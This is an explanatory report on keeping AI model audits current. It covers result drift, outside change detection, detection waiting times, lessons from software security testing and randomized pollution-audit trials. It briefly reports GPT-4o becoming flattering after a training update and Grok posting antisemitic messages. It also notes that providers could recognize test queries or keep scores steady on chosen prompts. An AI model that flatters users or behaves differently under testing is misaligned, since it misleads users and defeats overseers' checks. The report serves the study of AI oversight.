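Facchini measured how well an audit result holds up over time. A model read a startup's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, which revealed biases about gender, origin and education. Each run used 216 founder profiles, repeated 25 times, for 5,400 requests. Facchini made 248,400 requests in total, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

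The 2025 audit covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting service had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the access route Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. Given identical prompts, it now favored founders from elite universities by about €13,000, down from €17,000. Taken together, the nine biases Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). No individual bias had changed significantly under the strictest test, which corrects for checking nine biases with only 36 founder names.

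Five weeks later, GPT-4.1 gave almost the same result, which suggests that the shift over the year was more than random variation between runs. But Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders grew by about €34,000 in those five weeks, although the API reported the same version. Facchini couldn't determine the cause in either case. The 2025 run also didn't record which model answered, so the evidence about GPT-4.1 depends on the program having received the model it requested.

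Replacing a model changed the results more clearly. All four companies' newer models had a significantly different pattern of biases from the ones they replaced, although a year had also passed in three of the four comparisons. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave the ones it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk.

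Every model in every run favored elite founders, so the audit's general finding held even as its numbers changed. Facchini argues that a bias shared by many models can persist after the evidence about any one of them is out of date. Some findings from recurring testing may therefore remain useful after the tested model is replaced. A finding that particular safeguards withstood a particular attack probably won't, because it depends on the exact model and filters.

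Companies don't promise enough warning to keep test results current. Facchini found that companies' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and that OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months when their policies said six. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

Facchini recommends four routines for organizations that rely on a model they don't control:

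- Use a fixed version if the company offers one, and record which model answered each request.
- Treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed version label as a reason to repeat the audit.
- Measure the decision itself as well as the amount, since bias can move from one to the other.
- Keep the exact prompts and scoring rules, so that a change in the test doesn't look like a change in the model.

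*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) likewise proposes that companies building products on someone else's model test its updates before relying on them, as they would with other software.

### Detecting a change from outside

Testers can sometimes detect a change that a company hasn't announced. They collect a sample of the model's answers, collect another later, and calculate how likely it is that both came from the same model. Because an unchanged model may also answer differently each time, testers first need to measure that variation by comparing the model with itself.

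An early comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in 2023 found large differences in how the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. Researchers later tested services that claimed to run a known model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services with those from Meta's released Llama weights, and found differences at 11 of them. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a similar test on samples of generated text, and suggests that developers could share the work through community-run observatories.

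A cheaper method compares probabilities instead of whole answers. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average the results of repeated requests and compare that average with an earlier one. To test whether the difference could be chance, they pool all the measurements and repeatedly shuffle them into two random groups. If only 10 of 1,000 shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01, and the model has probably changed.

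In experiments, this method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks of one model would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking it questions from a standard algebra test. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for up to about four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 35% chance of changing within six months. The rate ranged from more than two a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. No provider confirmed the changes that the researchers asked about.

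Many APIs don't reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. An unchanged model will sometimes give one and sometimes the other, but a tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. With an even tie, an unchanged model would still give three identical answers in a row 25% of the time, so the method uses five prompts, which reduces the chance of this happening on all of them to about one in a thousand. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the method found lasting changes at eight, one of which matched a replacement listed in a provider's public changelog.

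These tests are better at detecting that something has changed than at showing whether the change matters. A switch to new hardware could set off the same alarm as weaker safety training. A new filter that acts only on dangerous requests might set off no alarm, because the answer to "x" would stay the same. A company could also recognize the test queries and handle them differently from other queries.

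OpenAI attaches its own label, called a system fingerprint, to some responses. Ristea and Mavroudis analyzed 69,600 observations of these fingerprints over two months and found that none of the six model names they checked, including the dated versions, was stable enough to identify one system. The probability study detected no changes at OpenAI, but the two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things, and a fingerprint may change when the model's answers don't. A tester therefore can't treat every new fingerprint as a reason for a full retest.

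### How long a flaw waits for a test

Suppose testers run a test every T days, and each test has a probability p of finding a certain flaw. If the flaw appears at a random time, the next test is on average T/2 days away. If the rounds are independent, it takes 1/p tests on average to find the flaw, so testers have to wait for another 1/p − 1 intervals after the first test. The average time to detection is

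T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

The probabilities below are illustrative:

| Test | Days between tests | Chance of finding the flaw each time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth, twice a year | 182 | 50% | 273 days |
| In-depth, four times a year | 91 | 50% | 137 days |
| Automated, weekly | 7 | 20% | 32 days |
| Automated, daily | 1 | 20% | 4.5 days |

The weekly test finds the flaw almost nine times sooner than the half-yearly one, even though each run is much less likely to find it. To find the flaw as quickly with in-depth tests alone, a government would need to run one every 21 days, or about 17 a year for each model. These figures exclude the time needed to run the test and report the result.

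The formula holds only for failures the test can detect. For any other failure, p is zero and the weekly test will never find it, however often it runs. The 32-day figure is also correct only if the rounds are independent, so testers would need to vary the questions from week to week.

### Two changes that users noticed first

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

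A scheduled outside test would almost certainly not have caught the flattery before users did. A half-yearly test has about a 2% chance of falling within a given four-day period. Even a test that began in that period might have reported too late, since the AI Security Institute's lightest tier of testing takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. A daily automated check with a 20% chance of detecting the problem each day would have had a 59% chance of catching it within four days, but only if somebody had thought to measure flattery. Outside testing would have had the best chance of finding the problem before users did if OpenAI had been required to submit the update to the testers before releasing it.

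xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, had three incidents in 2025 in which altered system instructions reached users. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update, as Chauvin and colleagues recount in their 2025 paper. After the instructions changed in July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages. Its replies on X are public, so users could see the problem as soon as it began.

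A scheduled test would have been even less likely to catch this fault, because a half-yearly test has only about a 1 in 180 chance of coinciding with a fault that lasts one day. Testers who used xAI's API would probably have missed it even on that day, because the altered instructions applied to the version on X. An automatic check before any new instructions take effect might have stopped a careless update. A rogue employee could bypass that check, so the company would also need to monitor what the chatbot posts.

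Users won't always find a problem before a test does. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, according to Chauvin and colleagues. A frequent automated test might well have found them sooner. Users who want help with something dangerous are also unlikely to report a model that gives it. Outside testing is therefore most useful for failures that are hard to notice or that users have a reason not to report.

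### Combining schedules and triggers

Given these waiting times, it seems better to use several kinds of test together. Suppose a weekly automated test can detect half of all flaws, and only an in-depth test can detect the other half. With the chances in the table, weekly tests alone would take an average of 32 days to find a flaw they can detect, and would never find the others. Half-yearly in-depth tests alone would take an average of 273 days to find a flaw of either kind. Using both would reduce the average across all flaws to about 152 days.

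Suppose that a known change to the model also triggers an in-depth test, with results after two weeks. If the change introduced a flaw, this test has a 50% chance of finding it. If it misses the flaw, the half-yearly tests take another 273 days on average to find it. The average wait for flaws that automated tests can't detect therefore falls from 273 days to about 150 (14 + 0.5 × 273), and the overall average falls to about 91 days.

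The statistical tests described above are cheap enough to run every hour, so they could alert testers to changes that call for a closer look. Testers depend on the company to report changes that these tests miss, such as a new filter. Good records also matter after an incident. Authorities in Europe and the United States acted quickly when reports emerged in December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualized images of minors, but Ristea and Mavroudis write that it is still unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI used to fix the problem.

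Abraham and Bucknall propose that a company's duties depend on how its model changes. A large shift in the model's abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. If the model's answers to a large set of prompts drifted past a fixed limit, the company would have to update its documentation. The company would also have to log changes to components, such as the instructions, filters, routing or tools, and disclose the log by a deadline. Companies might learn to keep their scores steady on the chosen prompts while the model's behavior changes on others, so the testers would have to replace some of the prompts regularly and keep others secret. New attacks published by outsiders wouldn't trigger any of these duties.

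*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends matching how often auditors check something to how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing things, such as a company's governance and safety culture, once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the API's behavior continuously. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety configuration, and would lapse or lose its grade if one of them changed materially.

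The meaning of "materially" is unsettled. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change in a model's abilities should require a new certification. If the threshold is too low, routine maintenance will invalidate results faster than testers can replace them. If it is too high, a company could make a series of small changes that add up to a very different system without ever triggering a test.

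## What routine security testing achieves in software

Companies have paid people to break into their software for decades, so researchers can measure how many flaws testers find, how quickly owners repair them and whether testers eventually run out of flaws to find. Testers nearly always find something serious, and repairs seem to speed up when a government lists the worst flaws and sets deadlines for fixing them. It is much harder to show that tested software ends up with few flaws left, or that testing reduces break-ins.

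### Four ways to look for flaws

Automated scanning is the cheapest form of routine security testing. Most publicly reported software flaws get a number in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A scanner contacts each machine on a network, identifies the software versions it runs, and lists the catalogued flaws in those versions. An organization can scan thousands of machines every day. The scanner can't find a flaw that isn't in the catalogue, and it usually won't detect that an attacker could combine two minor weaknesses into a serious one.

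Penetration testers look for those combinations. They try weak passwords, badly configured servers and custom software that no catalogue covers, and they use each success to get further into the network. But they usually have only a few days or weeks, and they attack only what the client has put in scope.

In a bug bounty, a company publishes rules and pays any outsider who reports a valid flaw. This attracts far more people than the company could hire, and it needs no end date. But the hunters choose where to look and are paid only for what they find, so they tend to go where flaws are easy to find or pay well. A month with few reports might mean that few flaws are left, or that the hunters have moved on. Somebody also has to read the reports. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports written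 with AI.

Financial regulators use a more demanding kind of test, the threat-led exercise. The Bank of England introduced a scheme called CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. A threat-intelligence team works out which groups would attack a particular bank and how. A second team then imitates those groups against the bank's live systems, usually for months. Only a few people at the bank know about the exercise, so it also tests whether the bank's defenders notice the attack and respond well. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review what happened, and the bank writes a repair plan for its supervisors instead of receiving a pass or fail. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required the financial firms that regulators select to do this at least every three years.

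### Do flaws run out?

Repairing flaws makes software safer in the long run only if it noticeably reduces the number left for attackers to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla doubted that repairs have this effect and questioned whether researchers should look for flaws at all.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about and tells the company, which publishes a fix. Attackers now learn of the flaw too, and many users are slow to install the fix, so some of them suffer break-ins. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the flaw independently. In that case the attacker uses it in secret for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices. The company then publishes a fix, and the public break-ins follow anyway. If p is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw,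 telling the company reduces the expected cost only when

p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub, or C_priv/C_pub > 1/p − 1.

The secret attacks would have to do more damage than the public ones if p is 50%, and more than nine times as much if p is 10%. Rescorla made some assumptions that favor disclosure, such as treating everyone who might rediscover the flaw as an attacker.

The value of p depends on how many flaws there are. In the simplest model Rescorla used, a program starts with N flaws, people find them at random, and the expected rate of discovery after time t is Nbe^(−bt), where b measures how quickly people find them. If testing is using up the flaws, the rate should fall. Rescorla examined four operating systems and found no convincing fall in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. The rate did fall in Red Hat 6.2, but other factors might have explained it. A constant rate suggests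 that there are so many flaws that repairs barely reduce the number left.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), repeated the test with better data. Rescorla had relied on a public database that didn't reliably record when a flaw had entered the software. Ozment and Schechter used the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, to trace each flaw to the version that introduced it. They covered fifteen versions over 7.5 years from May 1998 and counted 140 reported flaws, 87 of them already present at the start.

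Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a bigger drop than chance would explain. The study's statistical model estimated that people had found 68% of the old flaws by the end, and that the average gap between reports had grown from about 20 days to about 42.

But the decline was slow. Half of the reported old flaws took more than 2.6 years to find, and only 16 of the 87 were found within about a year of the starting version's release. If the model's 68% estimate is right, roughly 40 old flaws remained after 7.5 years of work by a team that cared about security more than most. New code had meanwhile added at least 53 more. An earlier paper by Ozment, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline, but Ozment later added a note to it telling readers to use the slower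 estimate.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox web browser. The number of known flaws per line of code fell over time in both. But the newest versions look better than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws. The flaw rate in newly written code rose and fell without a clear trend, so most of the improvement came from repairing old code.

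There is also evidence that flaws are not running out. If they were, repairs should become rarer. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found no sign of this in 292 reports on Mozilla's software, 66 on the Apache web server and 21 on the related program Tomcat. For Mozilla, the number of people repairing flaws rose and fell with the number of repairs. Studies of this type all lack a record of how hard people searched, a problem Ozment and Schechter acknowledge. A fall in reports might therefore mean that there are fewer flaws or that fewer people are searching.

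OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the web's traffic, shows how much the number of flaws found depends on the effort put into looking. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in the program for years. Companies then put money and staff into the project, and by the end of 2016 its developers had found and fixed 91 flaws. The count before 2014 was low mostly because few people were looking, and a short list of findings about an AI model could have the same cause.

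Testing can deplete the flaws in software, but the strongest evidence for this comes from OpenBSD, an operating system that kept most of its old code and received years of attention. At least 61% of the code in the last version that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed since the first, so a repair made in 1999 was usually still protecting users in 2005.

### How often two people find the same flaw

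Rediscovery rates matter to Rescorla's argument because they give a rough estimate of p. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 recorded flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and found that a second, independent party had also reported 12.7% of them. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organization RAND, examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and these exploits relied on flaws that had no public fix when the owners found them. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaws became public. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter more than 9.5 years.

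| Flaws | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|
| Microsoft products, 2002–2004 (an earlier count by Ozment) | Just under 8% |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |
| Private collection, within 90 days | 0.9% |
| Private collection, within a year | 5.7% |
| Private collection, over 14 years | 40% |

These rates depend on how researchers count. The first version of the paper by Herr and colleagues gave figures about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. Some of the apparent rediscoveries in Chrome turned out to be automatic reports from Google's own testing software, or several reports by one person. The security blogger hboeck criticizes the RAND study because the collection's owners may have shared their data only when it suited them. He also argues that the 5.7% figure depends on a doubtful assumption, since it counts only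 flaws that outsiders both found and disclosed. If a spy agency or criminal finds the same flaw and says nothing, that discovery doesn't appear in the data, so the true rate could be considerably higher.

By Rescorla's formula, disclosure is worthwhile at a rediscovery rate of 12.7% only if secret attacks do almost seven times as much damage as public ones. At 40%, they would need to do 1.5 times as much. But the formula leaves out much of the benefit of looking for flaws. Programmers learn from reported flaws and build general defenses, such as the changes to memory handling that made many OpenBSD flaws harder to exploit. Ozment and Schechter's count of flaws does not reflect the benefit of these defenses.

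Low overlap is also discouraging for a testing program because it may mean that many flaws remain after testing. Ablon and Bogart suggest that flaws may be so numerous that another one usually exists, or so hard to find that few people come across the same one. If flaws are numerous, repairing the 30 that a test team found does little to stop an attacker who would have found 30 others. The capture-recapture method leads to the same conclusion, since two lists with little in common imply that many flaws are on neither.

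### Scanning, lists and deadlines

Finding a flaw doesn't help until someone repairs it. Direct evidence about repairs comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. In 2021 CISA began publishing a list of flaws that attackers were known to be using, and ordered civilian federal agencies to repair them by set dates. The agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

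Agencies still made many repairs. In 2023, The Record quoted a CISA official as saying that agencies had dealt with more than 12 million instances of listed flaws in two years. The share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%. Agencies' exposure to these flaws on internet-facing systems fell by 79% in a year, even though the list had grown.

CISA also says that organizations repair listed flaws 3.5 times faster than other flaws. Some of that difference would probably exist without a list, because a flaw is listed when attackers are using it, and people tend to hurry when they hear about attacks. The numbers also come from the agency that runs the program, and there was no comparison group of similar agencies without deadlines.

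The federal order doesn't bind state and local governments, so they offer a partial comparison. Among those using CISA's free scanning service, the number of listed flaws exposed for more than 45 days fell by 31%. That is a large drop for a service that only reports flaws, but it is less than half the federal figure. The federal deadlines may explain the gap. However, federal agencies also have different budgets and staffing, and the two measures aren't quite the same, so the comparison is only suggestive.

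The average security of a scanning service's members can also improve without anyone repairing anything, if the organizations that join later have better security. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals* avoids this problem by following nearly 3,500 organizations that had all enrolled before April 2022. CISA reports that they made progress on both goals it checked, which were repairing flaws that attackers were known to use and taking exploitable services off the internet. But these organizations volunteered for scanning and might have improved without it.

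### Certificates and break-ins

Faster repair should reduce break-ins, but that effect is harder to measure. Cyber Essentials, a certificate the British government launched in 2014, covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, control over who can use which accounts, and defenses against malicious software. For the basic version, an assessor reviews an organization's answers to a questionnaire. The "Plus" version adds a hands-on technical check. Both certificates expire after a year.

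The government says that organizations with these protections make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Some of this difference is a selection effect, because only a few percent of British businesses hold the certificate, and they chose to apply for it. A company that applies probably already cares about security, has somebody in charge of it, and would have had fewer break-ins anyway. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 uncertified companies make a claim in a year, compared with 8 in every 1,000 certified ones. If the rate among equally careful companies without a certificate is 16 in every 1,000, certification halves the claim rate, and the rest of the gap comes from who applied.

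Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing the same companies before and after certification, or by offering help with the certificate to companies chosen at random. Some evidence supports the protections themselves. In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University checked 200 known flaws, all exploitable over the internet, against the networks of a few small companies. They judged that the five protections would fully or partly block nearly all of the attacks. They analyzed common attacks on paper, so their study can't show how many real break-ins a certificate prevents.

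The government's own evaluation in 2024 relied heavily on surveys and interviews with organizations that use the scheme. Most said it had improved their security. But people who have paid for a certificate aren't the best judges of whether it works, as the US military's experience shows.

### Weapons whose owners thought they were secure

The US Government Accountability Office (2018), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the military's security tests in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*. Between 2012 and 2017, testers found flaws that could have disrupted missions in nearly all the weapon systems they tested during development, often using simple tools. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

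The officials in charge of these programs had believed their systems were secure, partly because paperwork showed that the systems had the required security controls. Some dismissed the test results as unrealistic. The testers showed that a control could be present but ineffective. In one case, intrusion-detection software raised an alarm, but its warning light was always red, so the crew had learned to ignore it.

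Testing didn't guarantee that flaws were fixed either. An earlier assessment of one system had found 20 flaws, and only one had been fixed when the testers came back. They used the old flaws to take control again. Officials said they had worked out a solution but hadn't put it in place, and blamed a contractor's error. Without the second test, the officials might have gone on believing that the flaws were fixed.

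The Office thought the tests had found only a fraction of the flaws. The tests lasted days or weeks, while a foreign government could spend months or years on an attack, and the testers weren't allowed to use some methods or attack some parts of the systems. This review is probably the best argument for independent testing of AI models. It gives much less reason to trust a model that passes, since these brief tests found serious problems in almost every system and still missed a lot.

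### Continuous checks and AI flaw-hunters

Security testing is changing quickly. The US government's FedRAMP program sets the security checks that cloud services need before federal agencies can use them. Under the traditional process, a company describes its protections in a long document, an independent assessor tests them every year, and the company submits monthly scan results. A new version called FedRAMP 20x, which began in March 2025, replaces much of the document with automated checks that the company runs repeatedly on its live systems. If somebody switches off encryption, the check can reveal it within days, while an annual assessor might not notice for months. Independent assessors still have to look for problems that the automated checks don't cover.

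AI has made flaws easier to find. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting it. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. It must have been missing from both OpenBSD counts described above, although the longer one covered 22 years.

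OpenAI has given models to security engineers who look for flaws in free software. It says its tool independently identified four of six flaws that the developers of dnsmasq, a small networking program, later fixed. That overlap is much higher than the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues measured among human researchers and older tools. Six flaws in one program are a small sample, but many searchers now use similar models, so they may well find the same flaws. If so, when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker is likely to find it soon, which makes a quick repair more valuable.

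Governments have begun to shorten their deadlines for repairing flaws. In June 2026 CISA replaced its earlier repair rules with a new directive, warning that AI may leave defenders even less time between the release of a fix and an attack. It also cited AI's effect on the number of flaws people find, according to Inside Privacy. Under the new rules, agencies rank a flaw by whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it would do. Agencies now have three days to make the most urgent repairs, as HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* reports. In the RAND data, which ended in 2016, skilled people took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

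Yearly penetration tests were never meant to keep up with changes on this scale, and security teams now rely on them less. A proposal to test AI models twice a year because security testers do so therefore copies a schedule that the security field is moving away from.

### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

CISA can order an agency to repair a particular flaw because the flaw has a CVE number that everyone uses. However, Shi and colleagues found that 136 of the 263 OpenBSD flaws they studied had no CVE number, and that a single number sometimes covered several Firefox flaws. Even so, no catalogue of AI model failures is as widely used as the CVE list. Two testers may describe the same weakness differently, or use the same words for different weaknesses. Even a model's name doesn't reliably identify the system that failed, as the study of system fingerprints found.

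A retest is also much simpler for software. The tester runs the same attack on the repaired program and sees whether it still works. An attack on a language model may work only some of the time. Suppose it succeeds in 10% of attempts and the company's repair does nothing. If the tester tries the attack 20 times, there is a 12% chance that every attempt will fail and the repair will look successful. The tester needs 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. People may also disagree about whether a model's answer is harmful enough to count, while they rarely disagree about whether someone has taken over a server.

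Software repairs usually work, but about 7% of security fixes in open-source projects fail to fix the vulnerability completely, and nearly 5% damage the software in some way. A tester checking a repaired model also has to try similar attacks, because these may still work. A government would need to measure how often repairs to models fail when testers vary the attack before it could treat a repaired model like repaired software.

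Repairs to a model also have less time to add up. OpenBSD improved because its developers kept most of the old code, so each repair kept protecting users for years. AI companies often replace a model within a year or so, and a newly trained model may bring back an old failure or have new ones. If people found a model's flaws as slowly as they found OpenBSD's, they would have found fewer than half by the time the company retired the model. Developers can carry some lessons forward by training each new model on the failures of the last one, but a tester has to check whether this worked.

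Rescorla's argument against disclosure depends on users being slow to install fixes, so it is weaker for AI models that a company runs on its own servers. The company can repair such a model for everyone at once and then publish the details. If the repair works, attackers gain little from reading about the flaw, and disclosure is worthwhile even when the chance of rediscovery is small. This doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't repair the copies that people already have.

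### Where it still works

Much of a deployed AI system is ordinary software, so routine security tests work on it. Scanners can look for catalogued flaws in the servers that run the model. Penetration testers can try to steal its weights, read other customers' conversations, or get one of the model's tools to open files it shouldn't. These are serious risks, and Brundage and colleagues include information security among the four kinds of risk an audit of an AI company should cover. They also mention penetration testers as a precedent for giving auditors access, since companies already show these testers sensitive material under strict terms.

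Filters can be tested partly like ordinary software and partly only with statistics. A tester can establish, as with a firewall, whether or not every request passes through the filter, including requests from older apps and through partner companies. Whether the filter recognizes a dangerous request in unfamiliar wording is a statistical question, and the rate of rare failures is hard to estimate.

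AI testers could also adapt the threat-led exercises by having a team imitate a particular kind of criminal and attack a deployed system without warning the staff who monitor it. Testers would learn whether the company notices the misuse and how long it takes to shut the account, which they cannot learn from a score on a set of test questions.

The habits security teams have built around testing may be even more useful than the tests. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, the owner gets a fixed time to repair it, and the finder checks the repair before the details become public. A government could do the same with attacks on deployed AI models by keeping a list, setting a deadline for each entry and publishing how many companies meet the deadlines. CISA's experience suggests that such a list can speed up repairs even without fines. For models, each entry would have to describe a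 family of attacks instead of a single prompt, and the retest would have to include versions the company hasn't seen.

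## Inspections and audits in regulated industries: trials and failures

In some studies of factories and other workplaces, a lottery decided which sites got an inspection or which rules their auditors followed. A lottery spreads careful and careless sites about evenly between the groups, so a later difference is probably due to the inspections or the rules. These studies therefore avoid the selection effect that makes the Cyber Essentials figures hard to interpret. Two of these trials took place in the Indian state of Gujarat.

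### Gujarat's pollution auditors

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court required polluting industries to have outside audits (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 2019). Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

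Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 to carry out in full, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

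Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system for two years. They took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
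- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants under the old rules to check the auditors' reports. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. They reported readings just below the limit at 73% of plants, while the colleges found such readings at only 19%. Across all pollutants, the auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

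The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones, so the improvement wasn't due to better auditors joining the new system.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the Board saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a punishment.

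The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The higher fee was probably not enough by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the old way, while the fee rose by about 21,000. An auditor could have made more money by taking the higher fee and still inventing the numbers, but the back-checks made that risky. Reported pollution also jumped when the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing.

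Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Unlike the back-checks, which were unannounced, the audits took place on dates agreed with the plant, so a plant could run cleaner that day.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, using software to pick the auditor. But by 2019 it hadn't introduced the repeat measurements on site, and officials were checking reports at their desks instead. The officials gave 3ie no reason, but 3ie suggests that the Board may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors may have had some influence. The trial's 80% figure doesn't apply to the statewide version, which stopped plants from choosing lenient auditors but lacked the measurements that catch auditors who invent numbers.

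### More inspections with little effect

The Board also sends its own inspectors to plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial, run alongside the first one, that doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the Board to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the extra visits than on the visits the Board had chosen itself. When the Board chose, it concentrated on the plants it thought were dirtiest. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while the worst could expect as many as ten. In the researchers' simulations, an inspection chosen by the Board reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. That ratio depends on the simulation model, although the researchers used the trial to set the model's main values.

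Random assignment helped in the trial where it determined which auditor a plant got, because plants could no longer pick lenient ones. It didn't help in the trial where it determined which plants were inspected, because it sent inspectors to many plants where there was little to find. Some random visits are still worth making, because the Board had poor information about which plants were polluting, and a regulator that inspects only the plants it suspects will miss polluters it doesn't suspect.

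A government that doubled its AI tests could be disappointed in the same way if the extra tests went to models or abilities that already looked harmless. There are only about a dozen leading developers, so it could visit them all, but it would still have to choose which versions, tools and kinds of misuse to examine closely.

### Workplace inspections and injuries

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered. Inspected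 firms were no more likely to close, and the study found no loss of jobs or sales.

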